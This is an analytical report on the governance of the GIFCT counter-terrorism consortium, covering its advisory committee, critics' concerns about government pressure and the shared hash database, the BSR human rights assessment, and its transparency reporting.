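The Independent Advisory Committee, which advises the board but cannot overrule it, began with 21 members. Seven represented governments, two represented intergovernmental bodies, and seven came from universities and academic research centres. The other five came from elsewhere, including the Hewlett Foundation and Inclusive Aotearoa Collective, a New Zealand community project. The critics who had refused to apply complained that the committee consisted "almost entirely of government officials and academics". That slightly overstates their share, which was 16 of the 21 seats, and the critics' refusal to apply helps to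 explain the imbalance. The committee elected Bjørn Ihler, a survivor of the 2011 attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya, as its first chair.

Outsiders could also take part through working groups. GIFCT planned groups on subjects such as the effects of algorithms, legal obstacles to sharing data, and crisis response, and had six by June 2020. Some organisations that had refused to join the committee joined these groups because they thought GIFCT's growing influence made it worth contributing their expertise.

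Companies also have to qualify before they can join. In GIFCT's *Membership*, it sets out six criteria:

- a public policy that prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity
- a way for users to report content and appeal against decisions
- an interest in new technical tools
- regular transparency reports that include numbers of removals
- a public commitment to human rights under the UN's principles for business
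- support for civil society groups that challenge extremism

An older version of the conditions for entry was less strict on human rights and did not mention the UN principles. GIFCT used to send applicants that fell short to Tech Against Terrorism for help, but its own staff now advise them. The conditions matter most to small platforms that would not otherwise publish reports or hear appeals.

### What changed and what stayed the same

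The table compares the consortium as it was before September 2019 with the organisation that replaced it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Partnership of companies with no legal entity | US non-profit, which files tax returns as a private foundation |
| Who decides | Founding companies, with a rotating chair | Operating Board of founding companies, with a rotating chair; since 2024, up to two elected members as well |
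| Who pays | Founding companies | Founding companies, joined by other members from 2021 |
| Who advises | Governments, UN bodies, researchers and campaigners, through meetings and workshops | A standing advisory committee, working groups and a wider forum |
| What GIFCT publishes | A first transparency report, in July 2019 | Regular reports, the committee's annual advice and tax returns, but not the content behind the hashes |

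GIFCT's legal form changed most, but the new arrangements for advice were also an improvement on occasional workshops. Outsiders now have named representatives, scheduled meetings and annual reports to refer to. Regular reporting had already begun, as GIFCT released its first transparency report two months before it announced the restructuring, but the non-profit's tax returns were new.

GIFCT's money still comes from the industry, though from more companies than before. The founders' control over decisions changed least. They chose the structure, took all the original board seats and kept the power to change the rules. According to GIFCT (2025), the board used that power in 2024 to revise the bylaws and encourage wider participation, so even a change that loosened the founders' control needed their consent.

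### Independent of whom?

In the introduction to its report for 2024, GIFCT called itself a "tech-led nonprofit organization" and, a few paragraphs later, an "independent nonprofit organization". These descriptions may conflict, depending on whom GIFCT is supposed to be independent of.

GIFCT is largely independent of any single company. In 2019 a senior Facebook executive was its public face, and Facebook's rivals had to work through whichever company held the chair. A year later it had a director who worked for none of these companies. No company holds a majority on the board, and GIFCT has continued to operate since X, one of its four founders, left. Its reserves would give it time to adjust if another large contributor stopped paying, but its revenue is about $3 million, so it could not ignore the loss for long.

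It is also formally independent of governments, which have no votes on the board and do not fund its operations. Critics doubted that this was enough, because they feared that officials on the committee would press companies to remove lawful speech under the companies' own rules, without court review. Rasmussen's career in US counter-terrorism did little to reassure them, and they asked him to explain his past remarks about the dangers of encryption.

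The shared database makes that fear more serious. If a government persuades one company to remove a video, and the company then adds the video's hash to the database, other members may find and remove copies without hearing from the government. GIFCT's criteria for the database and the other members' own reviews limit this. Officials could also put the same pressure on a company directly, without a committee seat. Keeping governments off the committee would therefore remove only part of the risk, and would deprive GIFCT of people who know about attacks and have to respond to them.

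GIFCT is not independent of the companies as a group. Suppose its director decided to let outside auditors examine the content behind the hashes, as critics had asked, and every company on the board objected. The director could argue, complain in public or resign, and the advisory committee could protest, but neither could make the audit happen. The staff answer to the board, and the board's members answer to the companies that employ them.

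The companies had a reasonable case for keeping control. They hold the content, employ the moderators and would be unlikely to share sensitive information through a body that governments could direct. Civil society groups also thought that governments already had too much influence. But the founders could have given some board seats to people who worked for neither companies nor governments, such as human rights lawyers or researchers, with votes on audits and the database rules. They left that option out of the 2019 plan, and the revised bylaws reserve the two additional seats for other member companies.

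## What power does GIFCT's advisory committee have?

The Independent Advisory Committee is the main way outsiders take part in GIFCT's governance. Its members can question the Operating Board, comment on its plans and criticise its record, but they cannot make the board do anything. Their influence in practice depends on the committee's rules, who its members are and what the board has done with their advice.

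### The rules

Under its current terms of reference (GIFCT, 2026), the committee recommends priorities, assesses progress on them and advises the board on strategic problems. It meets at least four times a year, early enough for the board to receive its comments two weeks before each board meeting. By the end of September it should also deliver an annual report that assesses the past year and proposes priorities for the next.

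Several rules limit the influence of companies and governments on the committee:

- 60% of the members must come from non-governmental bodies.
- The chair may not represent a government or a member company.
- Academics may not outnumber the other civil-society members.
- A government can have a seat only if it belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition.

The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments, founded in The Hague in 2011, that have promised to support free expression, privacy and other human rights online. Limiting government seats to coalition members keeps out governments such as China's and Russia's, which might use a seat to pursue dissidents abroad. But the coalition's promises are not legally binding, and a government that made them can still press a company to remove lawful speech.

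The board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations, share summaries of its minutes, and send its chair or a representative to the committee's quarterly meetings. The committee's chair sits on the board without a vote. GIFCT's staff must answer requests for information, but only "to the extent it is possible".

The committee depends on GIFCT for money and staff. GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor and employs the committee's secretariat, which it manages jointly with the chair. The other members are volunteers, although GIFCT covers costs for those from outside government if they ask. Paying the chair is reasonable, since the work takes time and an unpaid post would suit only people whose employers could spare them. But it means GIFCT pays the person leading the assessment of it.

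The board also has some influence over the committee's membership. Members elect the chair and recruit their own successors, but the board endorses both choices, and the terms do not state what happens if it refuses. If the chair breaks the committee's rules, the board can ask the vice-chair to take over until a replacement is found. GIFCT's governance page says that the board "periodically reviews and updates" the committee's composition.

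Two-thirds of the committee's members can also expel a colleague whose conduct harms, among other things, GIFCT's reputation. This rule is unlikely to become a tool for silencing critics because the decision belongs to the committee and not to the companies, but it could still discourage members from criticizing GIFCT publicly.

The committee's position has mostly improved since its interim terms (GIFCT, 2021). Those terms did not require the board to respond to advice and set no 60% minimum. They also made consensus the norm for decisions, which gave a single government or organisation a good chance of blocking criticism. The committee now decides by majority and records dissenting views.

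The current terms are worded more weakly than the interim ones in one respect. The committee was to "evaluate" the criteria for joining GIFCT and is now to "advise on" them. GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), a call for new committee members, still included evaluating the criteria and added evaluating whether member companies keep their commitments. The terms of January 2026 do not mention that second task. GIFCT may have copied old text into the call, which also named Twitter as a current board member after X had left.

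### Who the members are

The table shows the committee at three points in time. The figures for 2020 come from a transparency report by GIFCT (2020), and those for 2025 from GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), which the committee wrote. The last column is a count of the names on the governance page.

| | June 2020 | March 2025 | August 2026 |
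|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society, including academics | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Governments | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Civil-society share | 57% | 50% | 56% |

GIFCT describes the committee as having a civil-society majority, but in March 2025 civil society held exactly half the seats. Its share may also have been below the 60% minimum in August 2026. GIFCT lists the chair and vice-chair separately from the ten people under civil society. If they are additional to those ten, civil society held 12 of the 20 seats, exactly 60%; otherwise, the committee was breaking its own rule.

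Canada, France, New Zealand, the European Commission's home affairs department and the UN counter-terrorism body CTED appear on the committee's membership lists for both 2020 and 2026. Between those years, Ghana, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States left, and Australia, Germany and the Netherlands joined. The number of governments fell from eight in March 2025 to six in 2026, so at least two left in that period.

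GIFCT does not explain these departures on its governance page. The United States probably left because a government must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition to have a seat, and in a January 2026 memorandum President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from the coalition and dozens of other international bodies. It may have left the committee earlier for some other reason. The coalition rule does not explain the departures of Britain, Japan and Ghana, which have all been members.

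Term limits are another possibility. Members serve for three years at most, with a little leeway so that they do not all leave together. But Canada, France and New Zealand have apparently been on the committee for six years, so GIFCT cannot have applied the limit strictly to governments.

The loss of Britain and the United States matters more than a count of members would show. Britain had pressed the companies to set up the forum, and most of GIFCT's largest member companies are American. Both governments know a lot about terrorism, and they no longer have to discuss GIFCT's work in front of civil society.

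The civil-society seats have also shifted from organisations to individuals. In 2020, GIFCT listed the organisations that had joined, including Swansea University and the Observer Research Foundation. By August 2026, nine of the ten people listed under civil society were serving as individuals. The tenth represents the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, the only non-governmental organisation on both lists. Individuals can speak without clearing their words with an employer, but they have no organisation to help with the reading, and few people would notice if one resigned in protest.

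### The argument about government seats

Human rights groups explained why they refused to apply for seats on the committee in letters from February and July 2020, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2020). They objected mainly to informal pressure from governments, which they called extralegal censorship.

A government that uses a law to get a video taken down has to name the law, and the person who posted the video may be able to challenge the order in court. But companies' own rules often prohibit more than the law does. An official who persuades a company that a video breaks those rules can have it removed, often worldwide, without a judge considering it. The groups predicted that governments would "almost certainly" use their influence in GIFCT to get removals this way.

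They also pointed to evidence that the companies were already removing too much, including journalism, satire and footage of abuses in Syria and Yemen that prosecutors might need. They blamed this partly on broad definitions of support for extremism and reliance on governments' lists of terrorist groups, and thought closer contact with officials would make both problems worse.

The groups' argument is partly weak because officials can put the same pressure on a company without having a seat on the committee. The committee does not review posts or add hashes. The groups had a stronger case about indirect influence. A government on the committee can argue year after year for broader criteria, and it gets to know the people who apply them.

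The groups had other reasons to stay out. Some charities receive money from governments that would sit on the committee, or face surveillance or reprisals from those governments. The groups also expected officials to have more influence than campaigners. And they thought that taking part would make GIFCT look as if it had consulted its critics, which the February letter called "window-dressing".

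GIFCT answered the February letter in private. The people who joined the committee did not address the letter directly, but two of them explained in GIFCT's announcement of the first members why they were taking part. Albert Antwi-Boasiako, Ghana's national cybersecurity adviser, saw an opportunity for countries of the Global South to improve their dialogue with technology companies. Anjum Rahman, of New Zealand's Inclusive Aotearoa Collective, hoped to represent civil society "so that people are free to hold power to account". Neither discussed the danger of government pressure. They argued that somebody should speak for the people they represented, which is fair, since the companies were going to set up the committee with or without the critics.

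In its 2020 transparency report, GIFCT disclosed that it had received one government request about content in the hash database over the previous year. The request came from British law enforcement, and GIFCT told them to ask the member companies, since it held only hashes. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the groups' fear has come true. They were worried about pressure on companies, which GIFCT would not necessarily know about, and the committee had barely started meeting when GIFCT published the figure.

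The committee's two published annual reports contain no request to remove particular content. In the more recent one, the committee suggested that GIFCT reconsider how far its database should extend beyond the UN's terrorist listings. The human rights groups had warned about a growing database. But the suggestion is not good evidence of covert censorship, because other critics had objected that relying on the UN list left out much far-right violence, and the committee recommended consulting human rights organisations as well as governments.

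The prediction about unequal influence has been more accurate. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), the committee reported that governments had actively given feedback and contributed to its reports, while some civil-society members had been less engaged because they lacked capacity. Some members had left, and the committee had removed others who did not attend its quarterly meetings. It called the balance between governments and civil society a "top concern". The groups that refused to join probably made this imbalance worse, since several had staff who worked on these questions.

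### What the committee asked for

The 2023 report was the committee's first formal annual report and came more than three years after its first meeting. Ghayda Hassan was chair by then. The committee praised GIFCT's transparency reporting and its efforts to recruit new members, and admitted that it had sometimes delivered its advice late. Much of the rest of the report was about GIFCT's board.

Committee members complained that requests for advice arrived at short notice or without a clear question. GIFCT's staff acknowledged advice quickly, but the committee often could not tell which parts the board had accepted. The committee had repeatedly asked for a say in choosing a new executive director, but the board did not consult it. Naureen Chowdhury Fink took up the post that summer, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2023*. The committee's chair attended board meetings but could not freely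 tell the other members what the companies had decided.

The committee was also worried that some platforms had cut their moderation teams or relaxed their policies. It wrote that some current members were not meeting the basic commitment to deal with terrorist content. It named no company, but Twitter, which was then on the board, had dismissed much of its staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The committee asked GIFCT to hold the companies on the board to the same standards as other members. This is probably the boldest passage in either report, because it was aimed at the people the committee advises.

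The committee also asked GIFCT to decide by the end of 2023 whether it was a forum run "by tech for tech" or one that belonged equally to governments and civil society. It argued that in the second case the board should include people from outside the technology industry. GIFCT now calls itself "tech-led", and only companies have votes on the board, so it has in effect chosen the first option.

The committee summed up its aims for the following year as better communication among the board, the staff and itself; faster growth and more variety in membership; and a larger board with room for smaller platforms. It later counted 31 recommendations under these aims.

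### What became of the advice

In its next report, delivered in March 2025, the committee commended progress on "many" of the 31 recommendations and mentioned hurdles with "a few", but did not count how many GIFCT had carried out. The committee had asked the board to explain which advice it accepted, which it rejected and why, and it would have been useful for the committee to publish the same kind of list.

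| Aim | Progress the committee reported | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Communication among the three bodies | Nothing specific | A clear account of which changes the board had made |
| Wider membership | Seven new members in 2024, for a total of 32 | Many were subsidiaries, and the membership was not much more varied in region, language or size |
| Stronger board | New bylaws allowing five to seven seats, at least one for a small platform | The board had shrunk to three companies after X left |

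The committee also reported that GIFCT had streamlined its working groups, brought more companies into them and focused them on practical tools. It accepted that GIFCT could not control some obstacles. Platforms with a serious extremism problem, for instance, may not want to join a body that would expect them to deal with it.

GIFCT's governance page links to two annual reports but only one written response from the Operating Board. The later rules show more about what happened to individual recommendations.

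In 2023 the committee asked for written replies to its advice, explaining what the board would adopt and how, and what it would reject and why. The interim terms had not required this. By March 2025 the committee was describing a rule that the board and GIFCT could ignore its advice if they gave reasons, and the current terms require a "formal response and structured feedback". The board therefore accepted most of the 2023 recommendation, though the terms are less specific about reasons than the committee wanted and set no deadline.

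The committee also asked the board to seek its advice before deciding which companies to admit, to explain those decisions better, and to tell it which companies were in the process of joining. The current terms let the committee advise on the general criteria for membership but give it no role in decisions about particular companies. The board may still consult the committee informally, but no rule requires it to.

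The two cases differ because the board can write a reply in an afternoon without changing any of its decisions. Consulting the committee on admissions would let outsiders object before the companies had made up their minds, and would mean sharing confidential information about applicants.

### A missing report and a change of role

On 26 August 2026, GIFCT's governance page listed the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 but none for 2025. The committee may have been late, as the 2024 report did not appear until the following March, or it may have delivered a report that GIFCT did not publish. The terms require the committee to write an annual report and the board to respond, but do not require anyone to publish either document. This gap is serious because publicity is the committee's only sanction.

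The committee had also changed how it saw its job. For 2025 it replaced the 31 recommendations with three priorities taken from GIFCT's strategic plan. Most of the measures of success concern services the committee itself would provide: quarterly briefings on new threats, a list of companies for GIFCT to approach, and answers to members' questions.

These services are probably more useful to a small platform than more comments on governance, and they give volunteers something concrete to do. But accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. A committee that spends its year helping GIFCT carry out its plan has less time to assess whether the plan was good, and its members may feel awkward criticising work they helped with.

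### What advice without a vote can do

The committee has had most success with work that GIFCT's staff control. The best example is the working groups, which the committee criticised in 2022 and again in 2023 for being too academic and involving companies too little. By 2025 it was satisfied that GIFCT had improved them, a change that nobody on the board had much reason to oppose.

The committee has also had some influence on the board, though more slowly. In 2023 it asked for a smaller platform to join the board by the middle of 2024. The companies changed the bylaws that year, but other members took up seats only later. GIFCT's 2020 transparency report had already described the board as including at least one company from the wider membership, so the committee was pressing the founders to do what they had said they would do. Its pressure may have sped up the change, but X's departure had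 also left the board short of members.

The committee's advice has had the least effect where it would limit the companies' freedom to choose who runs GIFCT and who joins it. The board ignored the committee's requests about the executive director and faced no penalty.

Outside critics have sometimes achieved as much as the committee. The groups that refused seats got the human rights assessment they had demanded, though GIFCT might have commissioned one anyway. Still, an organisation that can publicly refuse to take part has some power over a body that wants to be respected. A committee member can use that power only by resigning, and it is weaker when most members sit as individuals.

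If the committee's chair had a vote on the board, the companies could still outvote her whenever they agreed. But directors of American non-profits normally have a right to see the organisation's records, and they take part in appointing its chief executive. A voting chair would therefore have known about the choice of executive director in 2023, even if she could not have changed it. However, she would also share responsibility for the board's decisions, and would probably find it harder to criticise them in public.

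The companies could also strengthen the committee without giving up any votes or letting outsiders overrule the board. They could publish its reports within a month of receiving them, reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, and let the committee hire its own secretariat from a budget set for several years. They could also promise to consult it before appointing a director or admitting a company. These changes would force the companies to explain themselves before a decision as well as after it.

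## What did critics say GIFCT kept hidden, and what did it then disclose?

The Independent Advisory Committee can ask the Operating Board about the hash database but cannot look inside it. Critics therefore had never seen the database they were arguing about, and much of what they asked for was a way to examine it. GIFCT has since published much more about the database, but its publications do not describe any outside check of whether the hashes belong there.

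### Douek's case against "content cartels"

The fullest criticism came from a legal scholar, Evelyn Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*. She used the term for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight, and GIFCT was one of her main examples. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A shared tool spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a news clip as terrorist content, the other members become much more likely to remove it. Without the tool, the error would have stayed on one platform.
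2. It hides who made the decision. The person who posted the clip deals with the platform that removed it and cannot tell which company added the hash. Members can also avoid blame more easily.
3. It strengthens the strongest companies. Small platforms are free to ignore a match, but few have the time and staff to check each one, so the larger companies' judgements tend to become theirs.
4. It gives weak decisions the standing of a joint body. After the Christchurch attack, members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes. Outsiders could not tell whether these included news reports that used part of the footage, or what share of the copies in circulation they covered.

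Mistakes can happen without bad faith. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a list of child abuse images, mistakenly listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain lost the ability to edit the site. Nearly everyone agrees on what is illegal in that field, but terrorist content is harder to define, and journalists, academics and campaigners often have good reasons to share it.

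Douek did not want to abolish such cooperation. She described JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that a young Polish man ran alone and that ISIS supporters had adopted. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic and could have removed everything in the language, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. She accepted that propagandists banned from one platform move to others, as some ISIS accounts moved from Telegram to a smaller app and then to a third. A small company may also resist informal government pressure more easily if it can point to an agreed procedure, though she noted that this is hard to test because the pressure happens in private.

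She was therefore willing to accept cooperation on content that is illegal and fairly easy to define, and that small companies cannot build the tools to detect. Child abuse images are the obvious case, and footage like the Christchurch video may be another. By contrast, she thought each platform should publicly justify its own rules on matters such as "glorification of terrorism". That is awkward for GIFCT because glorification is by far the most common label in its database.

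Her remedies follow from the argument:

- Independent experts should have enough access, and enough power to demand information, to check both the process and the results.
- Governments that push companies to cooperate should also require independent human rights audits.
- Companies should publish figures that outsiders can verify and that reward accuracy. Counting the hashes added rewards only adding hashes.
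- A successful challenge on one platform should lead to a correction in the shared database.
- Large companies may supply the technology, but they should not make all the decisions about what it looks for.

### The human rights assessment

In late 2020 GIFCT commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) compared GIFCT's work with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to look for harm to people's rights, reduce it and help remedy it. GIFCT paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control.

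Between December 2020 and May 2021, BSR consulted the member companies and about 40 other people and organisations, including victims of terrorism and people affected by overbroad restrictions on content. BSR withheld their names to encourage them to speak freely, so readers cannot judge whether the selection was balanced.

BSR's assessment looked mainly at future risks and excluded what individual companies did with the database. BSR did not test any hashes. Some readers of the drafts wanted it to examine GIFCT's responses to the attacks in Halle and Glendale. BSR agreed that someone should, but it had neither the time nor the remit. Its findings are therefore good evidence of which harms are plausible but weak evidence of how often they happen.

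BSR described GIFCT as one step removed from most of the harm, since members decide what happens to users' posts, but said it still had a responsibility to use its influence over members. People who knew small companies told BSR that many had no software for automatic moderation and had to check posts by hand, which complicates Douek's argument about those companies. But small companies also said that the database had greatly increased the amount of content they removed, whereas large ones treated it as a source of tips. Douek was probably right that the database has the most influence on small platforms, even if their staff look at the matches.

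In its reply to the assessment, GIFCT said that it had already refined its criteria for membership while BSR was still working.

### No outside audit of the hashes

Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology had long criticised the database's lack of transparency. Douek took up the criticism, arguing that nobody outside the member companies knew what was in the database or who had added any item, and that no independent body could audit or challenge its contents. Allison-Hope and colleagues found near-consensus among the people they consulted that a third party should review the hashes.

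The difficulty is practical. An auditor who has only a hash cannot see what it represents. The company that added it may have deleted the original file, and hosting terrorist content is illegal in many countries. BSR collected three possible solutions:

- Each company that adds hashes could keep the matching files for reviewers to examine.
- GIFCT could keep all the files in one place, although such a store would attract thieves and raise legal problems.
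- Reviewers could compare the hashes with a collection of known terrorist material, such as the one held by Tech Against Terrorism.

BSR thought the comparison was the most feasible option in the short term. It would confirm that many hashes belong in the database but would reveal little about the rest, because a hash that matches nothing in the collection might represent a new propaganda video or a harmless personal one.

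A small audit of the files themselves would still be informative. If reviewers checked 1,000 random items and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the database's 408,000 items, or roughly 1,200, were wrong. They could not check items whose files the companies had already deleted. But members added about 31,000 hashes per quarter in 2025, so an auditor who drew a new sample every few weeks could see many of the new files before they were deleted. The law might have to change before the companies could show the files to outsiders.

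GIFCT has partly met its critics' demands. Its *Transparency Report 2022* (2022) covered the first time it sampled and reviewed hashes. But GIFCT did the sampling itself, and its later review with START concerned the criteria for inclusion. GIFCT's chapter on hash sharing in 2025 gives neither an error rate nor the results of any new sample.

An audit would also guarantee little if the auditors lacked power. Douek's example was the Global Network Initiative, which companies including Google and Yahoo joined in 2008 after human rights scandals in China. Its audits failed to reveal how much data several members were sharing with the US government. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned from the initiative.

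### The focus on Islamist groups

The database's early focus on Islamist groups came from the UN sanctions list. Gavin Sullivan, a legal scholar who wrote a book on the UN's al-Qaeda list, has studied how such listing works. Governments propose the names, often relying on intelligence they do not publish. A company that adopts the list as a neutral standard also adopts those governments' choices.

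Allison-Hope and colleagues made a similar criticism of counter-terrorism generally. They thought GIFCT could help perpetuate the bias by running a database with the same focus, though they did not blame it for creating the bias. Muslims would then be more likely than others to lose lawful posts. Political activists told BSR that platforms had restricted their posts for using certain words or naming certain organisations.

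BSR saw no easy correction. It shared the worry of GIFCT's members that governments abuse their terrorist lists, but broader criteria could cover hateful speech that does not call for violence. It recommended defining the content by behaviour, as narrowly as possible, and increasing oversight as the database grew.

GIFCT accepted the criticism. When it announced its wider criteria, GIFCT (2021) said that BSR's recommendations had shaped every part of the work. At the end of 2025, about 169,000 of the database's hashes, or about 7%, were of material from the attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, all by far-right gunmen.

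That figure does not show whether the bias has shrunk. The attack with the most hashes, nearly 120,000, is the 2022 murder of a Hindu tailor in Udaipur, India, which two Muslim men filmed. Hash counts also partly reflect how many versions of a video exist. BSR suggested that GIFCT count hashes by terrorist organisation, but GIFCT's latest chapter on the database gives no such count.

Even a full count could be misleading, because ISIS ran a large media operation and a fair database could well contain more of its output than of any far-right group's. A better test would be to give reviewers comparable Islamist and far-right videos and see whether members had added both, which again requires access to the files.

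### Lost evidence of war crimes

An execution film made as propaganda may also be evidence against the killer. If a platform deletes the film and keeps no copy, prosecutors may never learn that it existed.

The Syrian Archive collects footage of human rights abuses in Syria. By 2020, according to Douek, it was in a long dispute with YouTube, which had deleted more than 100,000 of its videos. That year, Human Rights Watch checked the online posts, photographs and videos it had cited in its reports and found that about 11% were no longer available.

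Neither case proves that the shared database was responsible, since platforms remove content mainly under their own rules and with their own software. But the database could make such losses happen faster and across more sites. A copy of a film that YouTube has removed may survive on a smaller site until that site starts checking files against the shared hashes.

Most people BSR interviewed wanted GIFCT to argue for legal exemptions that would let companies keep possible evidence for longer, but did not want it to run an archive itself. According to Allison-Hope and colleagues, US law lets companies keep most removed content for only 90 days unless investigators ask them to preserve it. Some interviewees said companies had instead kept so much material that investigators could not find what they needed. BSR recommended that GIFCT bring the interested parties together and consider what to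 preserve after each major incident.

Members still withdraw some hashes because they no longer have the files, so the basic problem seems to remain. GIFCT now holds debriefs with governments and civil society after every Perpetrator Content Incident, and someone could raise the question of evidence there. But these incidents concern footage of recent attacks, so a video from an older war that a member finds in a routine search gets no such discussion.

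### No appeal against a match

Suppose a teacher posts a lecture that includes ten seconds of an ISIS video, and three platforms remove it after matching the clip to the same hash. She has to appeal to each platform separately. If the first one restores the lecture, nothing obliges the company that supplied the hash to reconsider it, and a fourth platform may remove the lecture later. She may never learn that a shared database was involved.

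Douek argued that centralised censorship should come with a centralised remedy. This might even help users of small platforms that cannot afford a proper appeals process. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggested that GIFCT automatically suspend a hash once a certain number of members had disputed it, then review the content against its criteria. At the time, only the company that had contributed a hash could remove it.

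Members must now offer users an appeal and can dispute one another's hashes, but GIFCT does not mention an automatic suspension in its latest account of the database. Users also cannot take part in any of this directly, partly because GIFCT, to protect privacy, receives no data about them and would not know whom to notify.

A user can also win an appeal when the hash is correct. In the teacher's case, the ISIS video belongs in the database, but the lecture should stay online. Members would therefore need to tell GIFCT why each successful appeal was granted, so that it could distinguish an incorrect hash from an acceptable use of the material.

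### The 2022 lawsuits

In February 2022 several adult performers sued Meta and the company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content, in a federal court in California. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to get performers who promoted rival sites into GIFCT's database, so that platforms would hide or remove their posts. FanCentro, one of those rivals, made similar allegations in a separate case. OnlyFans and Meta said the claims had no merit, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence to support them.

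In November 2022 the judge refused Meta's request to dismiss the performers' case. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling therefore did not establish that anyone had taken a bribe or that the database contained any performer's pictures.

At least some of what the performers had noticed also had an innocent explanation. Instagram restricts nudity and sexual content under its own rules, so a performer's posts could lose their audience even if a terrorism database played no part.

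The central factual claim should have been easy to test. A performer could supply the pictures in question, and somebody with access could compute their hashes and search for them. The tester would also need a record of deletions, in case a member had withdrawn the hashes before the search. But only GIFCT and its members could run the search, and Meta was both a member and a defendant. Given access, an independent auditor could have run it without waiting for a court, which would have helped whichever side was right.

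### What GIFCT did with BSR's recommendations

BSR expected its recommendations to take three to five years, so 2026 is a fair time to assess progress on them. The table does this for the main recommendations on the database and incidents, based on what GIFCT has published.

| BSR's recommendation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Define content by behaviour more than by group | Mostly done, although the UN list remains one route into the database |
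| Explain publicly how the database works | Done |
| Require human review before a company adds a hash | Unclear; GIFCT describes human review of matches but not of new hashes |
| Keep governments from adding hashes, and publish what they recommend | Governments have no access; the latest chapter on hash sharing has no figures for their requests |
| Plan for long-term oversight that includes outsiders | GIFCT's staff took over management from the companies by 2022; outsiders still have no access |
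| Hold a third-party review every year and publish the results | No sign of one |
| Give approved researchers access | Not done |
| Require members to disclose how they use the database | Not done; general figures for removals are enough |
| Review major incidents and publish figures on them | Mostly done, though not how much content each company removed |

GIFCT also adopted a human rights policy. It has been better at explaining its rules than at letting others test whether members follow them, partly because auditors cannot examine files that the companies are legally barred from keeping or sharing. These legal limits do not explain why members need not publish how many posts they removed after a match.

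BSR has continued to work with GIFCT. In 2025 the two ran human rights training for companies and supported five companies with human rights reviews, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). This work is useful, but it makes BSR a poor choice to judge whether GIFCT has followed BSR's advice.

### The first and latest transparency reports

According to Douek, GIFCT's first transparency report, from July 2019, was only 1,500 words long and revealed very little. Its main measure was the number of hashes in the database, which had passed 200,000. Just Security reported that 13 companies were then sharing them. Readers could not tell from the report whether the database's growth was a good thing.

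GIFCT's report for 2025 runs to more than 50 pages. In it, GIFCT counts hashes separately from distinct items, names the members that are connected or connecting to the database, and explains why members withdraw hashes. GIFCT also reports that members shared information about 113 incidents of offline violence during the year, of which 14 met the threshold for activating its procedures. BSR had asked for roughly this comparison, because outsiders who know only the number of activations cannot tell how selective GIFCT is.

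The more detailed figures also raise new questions. The table compares figures from the report for 2025 with the totals in GIFCT (2022).

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts from PDFs | 200 | 200 |

The number of videos fell by about 11,000 while members were still adding material. Members may have withdrawn many videos, perhaps after deleting the originals, or GIFCT may have changed how it groups similar videos. GIFCT does not publish the number of withdrawals, so outsiders cannot tell whether members corrected thousands of mistakes or lost the files.

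GIFCT's disclosure has not grown in every respect. Its *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) included a section on requests from law enforcement alongside the material on the database. The equivalent chapter for 2025 has no such section, although these requests were one of the subjects that made GIFCT's critics most suspicious.

GIFCT still does not report how many hashes each member contributes, so outsiders cannot test Douek's claim that a few large companies set the standard for the rest. It also doesn't report the number of matches or how often reviewers rejected them. Only the companies know how many users appealed and won. GIFCT requires every member to publish a transparency report at least once a year, but a company can meet that requirement by reporting its total removals without mentioning the database.

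GIFCT has some good reasons for caution about disclosure besides the risk of helping propagandists. For example, BSR warned that governments might demand more hashes if they thought the number was too low. Those reasons don't apply to the number of hashes members withdrew or the share of matches that were wrong.

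## Who has controlled GIFCT since it became independent?

Companies have held every vote at GIFCT since it became a non-profit. X, formerly Twitter, gave up its seat on the Operating Board in late 2024 or early 2025, leaving the other three founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, to govern alone until Discord and Twitch joined for 2026. The three founders still hold most of the seats and probably provide most of the money.

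### How X left the board

Elon Musk's Twitter became X in July 2023 and still had its GIFCT board seat in August 2024, when The Sunday Times reported that GIFCT's members thought X's position undermined the group's credibility. Khaleej Times's summary of the story added that GIFCT was worried about material Hamas had posted on X. According to New India Abroad's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*, the newspaper's case included Musk's decisions to let banned extremists return, allow anyone to buy a verification mark and dismiss much of the moderation team. X and GIFCT did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

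The newspaper attributed the complaint to GIFCT's members as a group. This is fair evidence that some members were unhappy, but it does not show how many were or whether any of them sat on the board.

X had left the board by 11 March 2025, when the GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee's *Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) noted that the board had shrunk after X's "stepping out". The committee did not say when or why X left. Its wording suggests that X chose to leave, though the committee may have been tactful.

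X remained a member of GIFCT itself until 2025. In its report for 2024, GIFCT listed X among 24 members that had connected to the hash database or were in the process of connecting, and people from X took part in that year's working groups.

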